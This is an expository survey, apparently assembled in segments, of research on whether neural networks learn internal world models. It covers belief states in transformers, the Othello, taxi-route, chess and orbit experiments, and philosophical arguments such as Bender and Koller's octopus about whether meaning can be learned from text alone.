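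The theory also predicted when a network would fail. If *x* is the chance of moving to each of the other two states, a symbol's influence changes by a factor of 1 − 3*x* per step. When *x* is above one third, this factor is negative, so the influence alternates between positive and negative, but attention weights cannot be negative. As predicted, a transformer with one attention head, the unit that computes a single set of weights, represented the beliefs incompletely in these cases, and adding a second head fixed the problem. The match with the theory was closest when states emitted their own symbol 20% to 60% of the time. It was weaker outside that range, including at the 85% used in the original experiment.

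### Processes made of several parts

Most situations involve several things changing at once, and the number of combinations grows quickly. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) ran five independent processes in parallel and gave each combination of outputs its own token. Nothing in the 432 tokens showed that they had parts.

Representing one process takes three probabilities, so representing all five jointly takes 3⁵ = 243. One of these is redundant because the probabilities sum to one, leaving 242 dimensions. Tracking the processes separately takes two dimensions each, or ten in all. Both methods predict equally well when the processes are independent. The transformer tracked them separately. In its activity, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation, compared with 135 expected for the joint method. Each process also had its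 own set of directions, nearly perpendicular to those of the other processes. Networks with 480 numbers at each position, more than enough for the joint method, gave similar results.

The next experiment replaced some tokens with random ones. This links the five beliefs, because a token that looks implausible for one process is probably noise, and an observer should discount what it implies about the other four. Tracking the beliefs separately is therefore less accurate. The networks still settled on about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps, and used more only later, if at all.

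The preference for separate parts therefore comes from the network and its training method as well as from the data. It helps a learner when the world consists of nearly independent parts, but otherwise it leads the learner to a wrong model at first.

Throughout the experiment, as in Mess3, the belief about each process corresponds exactly to probabilities for that process's next output. The results therefore show how the network organises this information, but not that it keeps distinctions that affect only later outputs.

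### Different machines that produce the same data

Computational mechanics, a theory of structure in random processes, describes which histories a perfect predictor must distinguish. In *Computational Mechanics*, Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999) group two histories together if they imply the same probabilities for every possible future. These groups, called causal states, and the transitions between them form the process's ε-machine. Shalizi and Crutchfield proved that no equally accurate predictor that groups histories is simpler. A causal state is a set of histories and, despite its name, need not correspond to any part of the mechanism that produced them.

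A perfect predictor needs no distinctions beyond these. Suppose state 1 of the two-state machine is really two states, 1a and 1b, which emit the same symbols and have the same chance of leading to state 2. No amount of data would reveal the difference, and training would not reward a network for representing it. *On the Computational Complexity of Hidden Markov Model Identification* (Zubia and Jansen, 2026) points out that adding dummy states or renaming existing ones produces an equivalent machine. Questions about identifiability therefore make sense only with restrictions, such as a fixed number of states.

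Even with two states, whether an observer can recover the hidden process from the symbols depends on the machine. Suppose the observer knows that the machine is symmetrical, as in the example, but doesn't know its two probabilities. Neighbouring symbols match 64.4% of the time, symbols two steps apart 61.5%, and symbols three steps apart 59.2%. The excess over 50% shrinks by a factor of 0.8 per step. This factor equals 2p − 1, where p is the chance of staying in the same state, so p is 0.9. The size of the excess then implies that each symbol matches the hidden state 80% of the time, or 20% if the state labels are swapped.

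If the chance of staying were 50%, however, the output would be fair coin flips, whether the symbols were right 80% or 99% of the time. The reliability of the symbols is identifiable because the machine has memory. Zubia and Jansen prove that a computer can always decide whether a given finite machine is identifiable, though for some families of machines the problem is coNP-hard, which makes a fast general method unlikely.

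The fractal needs explaining, because infinitely many machines could have generated the same symbols, and the network could not have determined from the data which one the researchers ran. Shai and colleagues' explanation is that every process has a minimal representation, and that networks learn beliefs in that form. *Identifiability and minimality bounds of quantum and post-quantum models of classical stochastic processes* (Riechers and Elliott, 2025) shows how to convert any of a broad range of models to such a form. Two models produce the same data if and only if their converted forms match.

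The minimal form can be smaller than any ordinary hidden Markov model of the data, because its coordinates don't have to be probabilities of states. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025) reports that transformers and recurrent networks (which carry information forward from step to step) find these compact forms. The networks run on ordinary computers, and "quantum" refers only to the mathematics of the forms. The networks recover the structure that matters for prediction, which matches the process the researchers built only if that process has no unnecessary parts.

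### From simulated processes to ordinary text

In principle the theory covers text, because for any collection of token sequences there is a hidden Markov model that generates it, though the model may need infinitely many states. But we can infer little from this about what those states are. They could reflect facts about the world, habits of writing or a mixture of the two.

*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) tested a case between simulation and real language. The language model Gemma-2-2B wrote ordinary-looking text while Jerpelea pushed its internal activity in one of eight directions at each token. The direction stayed the same 95% of the time and otherwise changed to one of its two neighbours on a ring. Jerpelea then trained a smaller network on the text alone. Because Jerpelea could calculate how each push changed the probability of every token, he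 or she could also work out what an ideal observer would believe about the current direction.

A linear probe on the smaller network accounted for 49% of the variation in the ideal belief. It identified the current direction correctly 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for the ideal observer and 12.5% for chance. But a probe on a control network, trained on text in which the direction could jump to any of the other seven, still accounted for 41% of the variation. Most of the first network's score therefore came from learning how each direction affects word choice, which does not require learning about the ring.

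The clearest evidence that the network had learned the ring came from its average activity for each direction. Jerpelea used only the text before the first change of direction, so that traces of the previous direction could not create the pattern. Of the 2,520 ways to arrange eight directions in a ring, the true one fitted the averages best. The true arrangement ranked near the middle in the control networks.

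Nobody can calculate the ideal belief for a language model trained on real text. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched the larger model Gemma-2-9B for groups of features that might represent beliefs over three or four alternatives, and chose 13 candidates. In five of them, the combination of features predicted the next token better than any single feature. None of three randomly assembled groups passed this test. Only one of the five also gave a positive result when Levinson intervened on the model's activity, and its score of 0.419 was not far above the best random group's 0.358.

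That group seemed to track whether a passage was in the first, second or third person, and most of the other candidates also concerned grammar or style. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary. Even if later work confirms the evidence, it would mainly show that the model represents uncertainty about the kind of text it is given, rather than about the world.

Network size is another constraint. A full belief about everything relevant to a text would need far more dimensions than any network has. Representing beliefs about twenty independent questions with three possible answers each would take about 3.5 billion dimensions if the network tracked every combination of answers, but only 40 if it tracked each question separately. Facts about the world are seldom independent, so a network that tracks them separately must lose some of the connections between them.

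The number of layers also matters. *A First-Principles Theory of Slow Thinking and Active Perception* (2026) proves that no transformer of fixed depth can approximate a certain hidden Markov model. This is a worst case, and *When can Optimally Trained Transformers Achieve Near-Lossless Token Prediction for non-Markovian Data?* (2026) shows that optimally trained transformers can come close to perfect prediction when a model with a finite memory approximates the process well. The two-state machine meets this condition because a symbol from twenty steps ago, taken by itself, shifts the belief only about 1% as much as the latest one. In other processes, old symbols keep their influence. For example, if the symbols describe swaps in a row of cups, one of which hides a ball, the first swap still affects where the ball is after a thousand more.

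Training may also stop before the network has learned distinctions that matter little for prediction. In the two-state example, the uncertainty about the next symbol is one bit without any knowledge of the past, 0.939 bits given the last symbol, and 0.921 bits given the last two. Remembering a second symbol therefore reduces the uncertainty by only 0.018 bits. When many distinctions improve prediction this little, a network can predict well with an internal model that is incomplete or even inconsistent.

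Longer training improves how well a transformer recovers the hidden process, up to a point. Farrugia-Roberts (2026), in *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, trained 16 transformers on Mess3 for ten times as long as Shai and colleagues had. The errors in the transformers' predictions and in the beliefs a probe read from them both kept falling. In one network trained ten times longer than that, the error in the beliefs stopped falling after about 50 million steps, then rose and began to level off. A finite transformer cannot compute the update formula exactly, and Farrugia-Roberts suggests that the network was converging on a close approximation. A simple mathematical version of this idea reproduces the shape of the error curve but not its exact values.

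Changing a model's design can make good prediction stronger evidence of a good internal state. A transformer can reread the earlier text at every step, so it may predict well without summarising that text anywhere. Gao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Belief States for World Models*, required a language model to write a summary of the situation and predict from that alone. A perfect prediction of the next observation then proves that the summary contains everything in the history that is relevant to that observation. A model that can still consult the history could predict perfectly even with an empty summary. In text adventures and simulated science tasks, the restricted model predicted one step ahead about as well as models with access to the history, and its summaries contained more of the correct facts.

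## Board games, taxi routes and orbits as tests of a learned model

Researchers have trained networks on lists of Othello moves, turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan and planetary positions. They then tested whether the networks had learned the rules of the game, the street map and the law of gravity, all of which the researchers know exactly. The networks predict well in all three cases, but the test results conflict, partly because the tests measure different things.

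### A board inside a network

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer to predict the next move from the moves so far. Each playable square had its own token, and nothing in the data showed that the squares form a grid or that discs change colour. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time. A second network, trained on about 112,000 tournament games, made illegal predictions 5.17% of the time.

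Memorising games cannot explain this. The researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves, removed every game that began with it, and trained another network on the rest. Its error rate was still only 0.02%. But some boards from the removed games may have been familiar, because different moves can lead to the same position.

To look for the board inside the network, the researchers trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20% of squares, not much better than the roughly 27% for an untrained network. Probes that were themselves small neural networks were wrong on only 1.7%, compared with about 26% for an untrained network, so the probes were not working out the board by themselves.

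They then altered the network's activity until the probe's output changed for one square, and let the network finish its calculation. They compared the legal moves on the altered board with the same number of the network's most likely moves. The original predictions averaged 2.68 errors when scored against the altered board, and the intervention reduced this to 0.12. On boards that cannot occur in a legal game, it reduced the errors from 2.59 to 0.06. The result on these boards is the strongest evidence in the study, because the network could not have stored answers for them during training.

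*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) explains why the linear probes had failed. The network represents whether a disc belongs to the current player or the opponent, rather than whether it is black or white, so the same calculation works for both players. Recovering the colour requires combining a disc's owner with whose turn it is, which a linear probe cannot do. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were right on up to 99.6% of squares. Adding a vector to the activity at each layer was enough to flip a disc in the network's representation of the board, and left an average of 0.10 errors. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that probes of this kind work even on a single-layer network.

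In the second half of a game, the correct list of legal moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the correct board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler rules may be enough to find legal moves once few squares are empty. Editing the network's internal board still changed its predictions in these positions, so the network probably uses both the board and simpler rules.

### Two routes to the same corner

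Predicting legal moves is a weaker test than it seems. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs deep, until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because the columns are rarely full.

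Their own tests check more than the next turn. Like the definition of causal states, they compare histories by what can follow them. Two histories lead to equivalent states only if exactly the same continuations are possible after both. The compression test takes two routes that end at the same corner, with the same destination, and checks whether the network allows the same onward journeys after both. The distinction test takes routes that end in different places and checks whether the network allows the journeys possible from one place but not from the other. Two corners might both allow a turn north and differ only in whether the driver can then turn east, so checking a single turn would miss the difference.

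The researchers took the start and end points of real taxi trips in Manhattan and computed routes between them on a map of 4,580 intersections. Each training sequence gave the start, the destination and then the turns as compass directions. One network trained on the shortest routes, a second on routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths to imitate traffic, and a third on random routes. All three predicted legal turns almost every time, and linear probes identified the current intersection in more than 90% of cases. For new trips, 97% of the first network's routes were the shortest possible.

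Vafa and colleagues also applied their tests to the two Othello networks. For the last column of the table, they replaced each move or turn with a random legal one 10% of the time, then counted the games or routes that the network completed without an error.

| Training data | Legal next move | Same state, same continuations | Different states told apart | Valid despite detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
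| Shortest routes | 100% | 10% | 20% | 8% |
| Routes with simulated traffic | 100% | 5% | 24% | 3% |
| Random routes | 100% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Tournament Othello | 95% | 0% | 27% | 5% |
| Random Othello | 100% | 98% | 100% | 97% |

The researchers also reconstructed a map from 6,400 routes generated by the network trained on random routes. Whenever a route took a street that does not exist, the drawing program added one, choosing the street that let the route continue for longest. The finished map had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that would need flyovers. As a control, the researchers inserted random errors into correct routes at the same rate, and the resulting map was much closer to the real one. The network's mistakes were therefore not just random errors in following an accurate map. But the drawing program chose the false streets to fit the network's routes,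 and nobody read them from the network itself.

The compression test is also very strict. For each pair of routes, it samples 30 onward journeys from the end of one, and the network fails if it gives any turn in those journeys a probability below 1% after the other route. If each journey had 50 turns, the network would fail half the pairs even if only about one turn in 2,000 fell below 1%. The network trained on random routes scored 100% when the journeys were one turn long and handled detours well, so its score of 50% could come from a map that is mostly right.

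The lower scores are more serious, but some could occur even if the network predicts its data correctly. Tournament players avoid bad moves, so a network that gives a legal but terrible move a probability below 1% may be predicting correctly. In the simulated traffic, the turns so far are evidence about which streets are slow, so even an ideal predictor could treat two routes to the same corner differently. The hidden state there includes the street speeds as well as the corner, just as in a tournament it includes the players as well as the board. Neither explanation applies to the compression score for plain shortest routes, because the best way from a corner to a destination does not depend on how the driver reached the corner.

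Large language models can show the same inconsistency. Vafa and colleagues gave several of them puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle with a complete set of clues, but it passed only 21% of the compression tests, which used different sets of clues with the same meaning.

### Searching for illegal chess moves

The random datasets were larger and more varied, so it is hard to tell which difference mattered. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 chess networks on datasets that differed in both size and variety. Three of the datasets contained random games, and three contained games by people or chess engines. On ordinary test games, the networks trained on the largest datasets chose legal moves at least 99.75% of the time.

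The researchers then had a program play White against each network from 1,000 different openings. The program always chose the legal move most likely to lead to an illegal reply. Every network made illegal moves in some games. The one trained on 10 million random games by ordinary next-token prediction did so in 97% of games, and one trained the same way on 16 million human games from the website Lichess did so in about 39%.

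This is the opposite of the Othello and Manhattan results, where random data worked better. Balogh and Jelasity argue that the Lichess network only seemed reliable because its play usually returned to familiar kinds of position. Its failure rate rose to 86% when games began with 60 random moves, which supports their explanation. But that is still lower than the other network's rate from familiar openings, so random games are not always better training data. More data reliably helped with both kinds of game.

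The training games had at most 150 moves, and many networks became unreliable soon after that point. The rules for moving a bishop do not change at move 151, so these networks had not learned rules that they could apply to games of any length.

Balogh and Jelasity also doubt that the chess networks use the board that a probe can read from them. In one attack on the networks trained on large datasets, more than 80% of the illegal moves were also illegal on the board decoded by the probe, so the networks often produced a wrong move even though the right information was present. But Balogh and Jelasity probed only the last layer, after which the activity just has to be converted into a prediction. Li, Hopkins and colleagues edited the Othello board from the middle layers onwards, where later layers could still use it. The chess networks may likewise use a board in earlier layers.

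### Orbits and the law of gravity

Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained them with a force. Newton's law gives the force between a star of mass *m*₁ and a planet of mass *m*₂ at distance *r* as

*F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂ / *r*²,

where *G* is a constant. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network trained on orbits would learn anything similar. They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, dividing each coordinate into 7,000 bins and giving each bin its own token. On new systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

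They then fine-tuned the network, training it further on the new task of predicting forces. For our own solar system, they supplied 1% of the true forces, and the network predicted the rest poorly. They repeated this with thousands of other systems and analyzed the predicted force strengths with symbolic regression, a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. Five samples gave five different formulas. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which leaves out distance, and another to sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁).

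Symbolic regression recovered Newton's law every time from the predictions of a comparison program that was given the true state of each system. The program had no physics built in and predicted each force by averaging the known forces in the two most similar states. The transformer could therefore have passed the test without Newton's formula, by identifying which states were alike in the ways that affect force.

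A planet's mass hardly affects its orbit, so almost nothing about *m*₂ can be inferred from the positions, and the test might seem unfair. Vafa and colleagues largely dealt with this problem by supplying two known forces from each test system. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both bodies move noticeably, but symbolic regression still gave a wrong formula, *m*₁/*e*ʳ.

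A more basic limitation of the data was that a network could predict every orbit perfectly using only geometry. The simulator itself used Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's position on its ellipse at any time without calculating a force. Calculating the forces gives the same ellipse for a single planet. The two methods would give different answers only in new situations, such as a second star passing by, and the training data contained none.

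Vafa and colleagues ran a smaller test on o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three large language models that newer ones have since overtaken. They gave each model a planet's position at 450 moments and the force at ten of them, without saying that the numbers were forces. Most of the models' predictions of the force at the other moments were poor. Newton's law must have appeared many times in their training data, so the test measured whether they would recognise that it applied. It also measured how well they handle long lists of numbers. In the example prompt, the planet's distance from the sun differs by only about 5% between the first and last positions, so joining the known forces with straight lines would have worked well without any physics.

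### Changing the inputs and the memory

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute much of the failure to the network's design. The network starts with an unrelated list of random numbers for each bin, so it has to learn which bins are close together in space. In the trained network that Vafa and colleagues released, a linear probe on these lists accounted for only 86% of the variation in the true coordinates. Liu and colleagues argue that without an accurate map of space, a network cannot compute distances, let alone forces. This is probably not the full explanation, because the probe examined only the lists at the input, and the network's accurate predictions suggest that later layers had a better map.

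Vafa and colleagues had also tried raw coordinates and found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues found that with raw coordinates, small errors grew as the network used its own predictions as input, until the predicted planets fell into the sun or flew away. When they added random noise to the earlier positions during training, the network became much more robust, and raw coordinates gave better predictions than bins for every amount of training data they tried.

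Even this network relied mainly on ellipses when it could see 100 earlier positions. Linear probes recovered the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.998, compared with about 0.9 for the forces. When Liu and colleagues let the network see only two positions, the result reversed, with about 0.999 for the forces and 0.9 for the ellipse. Two positions are enough under Newton's laws. If *xₜ* is the planet's position relative to the sun and *M* is the sun's mass, then after a short time Δ*t* the next position is roughly

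*xₜ₊₁* ≈ 2*xₜ* − *xₜ₋₁* − *GM xₜ* Δ*t*² / |*xₜ*|³.

The first two terms continue the planet's current motion, and the last adds the pull of the sun.

The equation also makes the probe's result less of a discovery, because a network that sees only two positions must calculate something equivalent to the last term to predict well. The task therefore required the quantity that the probe found. Li and colleagues warn about this when they discuss probes. The sun's mass was the same in every orbit, so the network could not learn how force depends on mass. Liu and colleagues chose two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's law. Someone choosing by prediction error would have picked the network with the longer memory, because it forecast orbits more accurately. Liu and colleagues suspect that the force-based network would do better in unfamiliar situations, but they describe this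 as speculation.

### Whether fine-tuning damages what it measures

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, blame the test instead, because fine-tuning changes the network and can destroy the knowledge researchers are trying to measure. When they repeated the orbit experiment, fine-tuning made the deeper layers discard quantities that change over time, such as speed and distance, and rely on constants such as mass. They recommend leaving the network unchanged and reading physical quantities from it with a linear probe.

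Using this method, they recovered the inverse-square relationship between force and distance in conditions outside the training data. Correlations with the true values exceeded 0.90 in some of their tests, but fine-tuning could reduce them to about 0.05. Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it is. In a supernova simulation, fine-tuned networks estimated energy accurately even though the original networks had predicted the explosion badly.

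This is a good reason to think the orbit network may have contained some trace of Newton's law, but showing that it used the law to predict orbits would require an intervention like the one on the Othello board. The fine-tuning result still matters to anyone who hopes to reuse such a network, because even if the information about force was there, fine-tuning on a closely related task did not use it.

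### Testing the rule directly

A probe can also read the correct state from a model whose rule for changing that state is wrong. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, demonstrate this with simple control tasks, such as swinging a pole upright on a moving cart. The programs they studied turn observations into an internal state *z* and learn a rule *f* for how an action *a* changes it. If the rule is right, then

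*f*(*zₜ*, *aₜ*) = *zₜ₊₁*,

where *zₜ₊₁* is the state that the program infers after seeing what actually happened. Their measure, latent rollout consistency, applies the rule many times without new observations and compares the result with the states inferred from the real observations.

In one demonstration, they added noise to an exact simulator's rule. Probes still read the state perfectly, but the consistency score and task performance both fell. They also found programs that did well on a task despite a low consistency score. One of these, TD-MPC2, has separate parts that choose actions and estimate future rewards. When the researchers removed these parts and planned with the learned rule alone, the versions trained on images did much worse on two of the three tasks. However, a low score does not always mean the rule is wrong, because small errors in the inferred starting state can also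 grow over many steps.

### Data, architecture or test

The Othello results depended mainly on the training data. The same kind of network passed almost every test after training on 20 million random games but failed badly after training on 112,000 tournament games. In Manhattan, the kind of data mattered as well as the amount. The network trained on simulated traffic did no better than the one trained on shortest routes, even though it had about ten times as many routes. Neither training set included many examples of a driver recovering from a wrong turn.

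A network's architecture also affects what it learns. In their 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues trained several kinds of network on the movements of an object along a line with five positions. All of them predicted legal moves perfectly. The researchers then fine-tuned the networks on new tasks and measured how consistently they treated histories that ended in the same position. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the transformer scored 0.48 and an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, scored 0.78. The orbit data fitted both Kepler's description and Newton's, and the length of the network's memory affected which one the network represented more accurately.

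The training objective can also lead a network to omit part of the state. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned Othello networks to output the whole board, some of the predicted boards had wrong squares but allowed exactly the same next moves as the real board. Next-token prediction trains a network more strongly to represent which moves are legal now than to track discs that matter only later. The transformers that tracked belief states kept information for later use, but they were trained on much simpler processes.

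A model's incomplete representation of the board can still be useful. A transformer already trained on Othello games learned to judge which colour had more discs with 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for one that started from scratch. Yet both scored about 0.70 on treating equivalent games alike, and that score alone would have suggested that the first network had learned nothing useful about the board.

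## The octopus argument that text alone is not enough

An Othello network can track discs it has never seen, and its tokens don't need to mean anything to it for that. Researchers disagree about whether a language model can learn what words mean from text alone. The computational linguists Bender and Koller (2020) argue in *Climbing towards NLU* that it cannot, however much text it has. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which about half of language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

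Bender and Koller imagine two English speakers, A and B, stuck on separate islands and sending each other telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at statistics, and in time it can predict how B will answer A. Then it cuts the cable and answers A's messages, pretending to be B.

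Small talk goes well, because a reply only has to fit what came before. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one and asks for suggestions. The octopus does not know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, so it repeats what B used to say to similar messages, "Cool idea, great job!" Finally, a bear chases A, who has only a few sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them. The octopus has no useful answer. When Bender and Koller gave the bear message to GPT-2, a 2019 language model, it generated "You're not going to get away with this!"

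### The premises

Bender and Koller use *form* to mean the observable part of language, such as marks on a page. They define meaning as a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is a communicative intent that a speaker can convey with it. Understanding an expression means working out *i* from *e*. Intents concern something outside language. For example, someone who says "Open the window!" has a window in mind. They also recognise conventional meaning, which an expression keeps in every context, but they hold that this too must connect to something outside language.

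Their argument then has four steps:

1. Meaning relates expressions to things outside language.
2. A text-only model's training data contains expressions and nothing else.
3. Nobody can learn a relation from data that contains only one side of it.
4. A text-only model therefore cannot learn meaning.

The first step is a definition and the second describes the kind of model the argument is about, so the argument depends on the third. The third step is false as a general principle, because Chadwick worked out the neutron's mass from records of other particles. But he had a theory of collisions, whereas the octopus has no theory of how people turn intents into words. A more defensible third step would be that without such a theory, the text fits too many possible intents. This claim about identifiability needs evidence.

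Bender and Koller give two simpler examples. In one, a model is trained on all the Java code on GitHub and then asked to run a program. In the other, a model is trained on text and unlabelled photographs, with nothing connecting the two, and then asked how many dogs in a picture are jumping. They agree that these tests are unfair because the training data lacks what the model would need. They also concede that real Java code includes unit tests, which specify what a piece of code should output, and that a learner able to recognise these would have partial access to meaning.

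The octopus also has much less text to learn from than a language model, since it has read only two people's chat. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, note that models were already giving plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult, so they retell the story so that the castaways may never notice the switch. Their version keeps the intuition that the octopus's messages mean nothing but drops the prediction that the octopus will eventually fail.

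### Harnad's dictionary

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad made a related argument in 1990. He asked how the symbols inside a machine could mean something in themselves, and not only to the people who read them, which he called the symbol grounding problem. Suppose you know no Chinese and try to learn it from a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. Each definition leads only to more symbols you can't read. Harnad proposed solving this by connecting symbols to sensory representations, such as the shapes that objects project onto the senses.

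He was writing about programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules, whereas Bender and Koller apply the idea to systems that learn. A dictionary is also poorer evidence than a library, because it seldom records what anyone did or what happened next.

Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that Harnad's solution works, because it connects one representation to another without explaining how either connects to the world. They imagine an implant, the sensorigraph, that records everything millions of people perceive and do throughout their lives. A network trained to predict the next few seconds of these recordings would tie words closely to sights, sounds and movements. But like a model trained on text, it would have only records produced by people's contact with the world. The recordings would contain far more information about the world than text does, but Coelho Mollo and Millière consider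 this a difference of degree.

### What assertions can teach

Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, formalized the point about unit tests. Programmers mostly write assertions that hold, so a line asserting that *x* equals 3 is a clue to the meaning of the code above it. To find the limits of such clues, the researchers imagined a learner with more help than text provides. The learner can choose any two expressions and any context, and ask whether the expressions have the same value there. It succeeds if, after finitely many questions about each expression, it can give the expression a representation that, together with the context, always shows which other expressions are equal to it.

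The learner can do this for sums of whole numbers. To represent 2+2, it goes through possible strings in a fixed order, asking whether each one equals 2+2, and stops at the first match, which might be 4. It uses that string's position in the order as the representation. It finds the same string for 3+1, so the matching representations show that the two sums are equal. The method works for any language in which an expression has the same value wherever it appears.

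Learning can fail when an expression's value depends on context. In one example, each short program contains a number *n*, and a function called leq() reports whether *n* is less than a fixed number M. The learner doesn't know M, which may be infinite, and must work out when leq() has the same value as True. If the two match for every *n* up to 1,000, M could be infinite, in which case they will always match, or it could be 1,001, in which case they will differ from *n* = 1,001 onwards. However many values the learner tests, it can't tell an infinite M from a finite one larger than all of them. The researchers prove that no method succeeds for every M. They also sketch an English version with the sentences "There is a number" and "*n* is less than it".

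This result is weaker evidence against learning from text than it looks. Someone who could run the programs and watch the output would face the same problem after trying every *n* up to 1,000. The obstacle is extrapolation, as it was for the falling stone, and grounding would not remove it. The definition of success also allows no errors. If only values of *n* up to a million mattered, the learner could find out all it needed about M with about 20 questions by halving the range each time. Merrill and colleagues say they prove nothing about natural languages, though they expect those to be harder.

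The positive result is also limited, because the learner learns that 2+2 equals 3+1 but has no way to connect either expression to four coconuts.

### Entailment in the probabilities

Ordinary writing contains few explicit assertions of equality, but it may reveal other relations, such as entailment. One sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation where the first is, so "I have two cats" entails "I have a cat". In *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) prove that a perfect predictor's probabilities reveal which sentences entail which, if writers behave in certain ways.

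In the simplest version, writers choose at random among all the sentences they believe. Anyone who has just written "I have two cats" also believes "I have a cat", and is as likely to write that next as to repeat the first sentence. Only some of these writers believe "I have a dog", so that sentence is less likely to follow. In general, sentence *x* entails sentence *y* exactly when

*p*(*x*, *y*) = *p*(*x*, *x*),

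where *p*(*x*, *y*) is the probability that a text begins with *x* followed by *y*.

Real writers try to be informative and brief. For writers who always do so, the test becomes

*p*(*x*, *y*) / *p*(*x*, end) = *p*(*y*, *y*) / *p*(*y*, end),

where *p*(*x*, end) is the probability that the text consists of *x* alone. Adding "I have a cat" after "I have two cats" is then as pointless as writing "I have a cat" twice.

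The proof assumes exact probabilities. The researchers estimated that applying the test to four-word sentences by counting sentences in a corpus would take about 10 billion sentences, roughly the size of the training data for GPT-3, a language model from 2020. Ten-word sentences would take about ten million times as much data. A language model can estimate the probability of sentences it has never seen, but the researchers doubted that the models of the time did this well enough.

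Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, then tried the test on real models, including GPT-2 and Llama 2. It distinguished entailed sentences from others well above chance on the main datasets, and generally worked better with models that predicted text better. But the theory implies that writers avoid entailed sentences, and the models gave them higher probabilities, so the test had to be reversed. The original direction worked better only in some cases, such as sentences that differed in "and" and "or".

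The likely reason is that people repeat themselves more than the theory predicts. In samples of books, reviews, news and other writing, between 0.2% and 1.9% of sentences were implied by the five before them. Writers who always avoided redundancy would produce fewer than one such sentence in 20,000. Many of the redundant sentences repeated a point for emphasis, and others summed up a review or drew the conclusion of an argument. Merrill and colleagues show that repetition meant to prevent misunderstanding would not reverse the test, but explanations leading up to a conclusion might.

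Text therefore contains traces of entailment, and language models pick them up. But the researchers used human-labelled sentence pairs to learn which test result indicates entailment. Their theory of how writers turn beliefs into sentences, which is part of the observation operator, was wrong, and anyone relying on it without labels would have drawn the opposite conclusions. A language model learns from what people actually write, so it doesn't have to use this theory and may represent entailment in some other way.

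### Whether a model's words refer

The octopus story combines two questions. The first is whether a text-trained model's words refer to things, so that its word "coconut" is about coconuts. The second is whether the model has the structure of the world right, so that it knows which materials would make a working catapult, for example. A good answer to one question may not answer the other.

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, take up the first. Suppose some ants happen to trace the words "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" in the sand, and a student called Luke texts you the same sentence. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, since it was Kurt Gödel who proved this. Luke manages to refer to Peano even though all he knows about him comes from one false sentence in an article.

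The philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam explained such cases by the history of a word. Luke belongs to a community whose use of "Peano" goes back to Peano himself, and the ants do not. People also rely on experts, so someone who can't tell an elm from a beech can still talk about elms. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that the words in a language model's training text have the same history, so the model's words may refer in the same way. They do not claim to have settled the question, because it depends on whether a model counts as a member of the community.

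A common objection is that a speaker must also intend to refer. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) accepts that a word's history matters but argues that intentions help determine what it refers to. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that a demanding version of this requirement would exclude young children, who never think about reference. A weaker version, which requires the speaker to implicitly intend to use a word as the community does, is more plausible. They leave open whether a language model can meet it.

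Coelho Mollo and Millière require more for reference than membership of a community. On their account, an internal state refers to something if it carries information about that thing through a causal connection, and if learning or selection gave it the function of doing so. For example, some cells in the brain's visual cortex respond to edges, and evolution selected them for this. Because they have this function, firing when no edge is present counts as an error. Smoke merely correlates with fire, so smoke without fire is not an error. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) attributes the same two conditions to the latest version of their theory.

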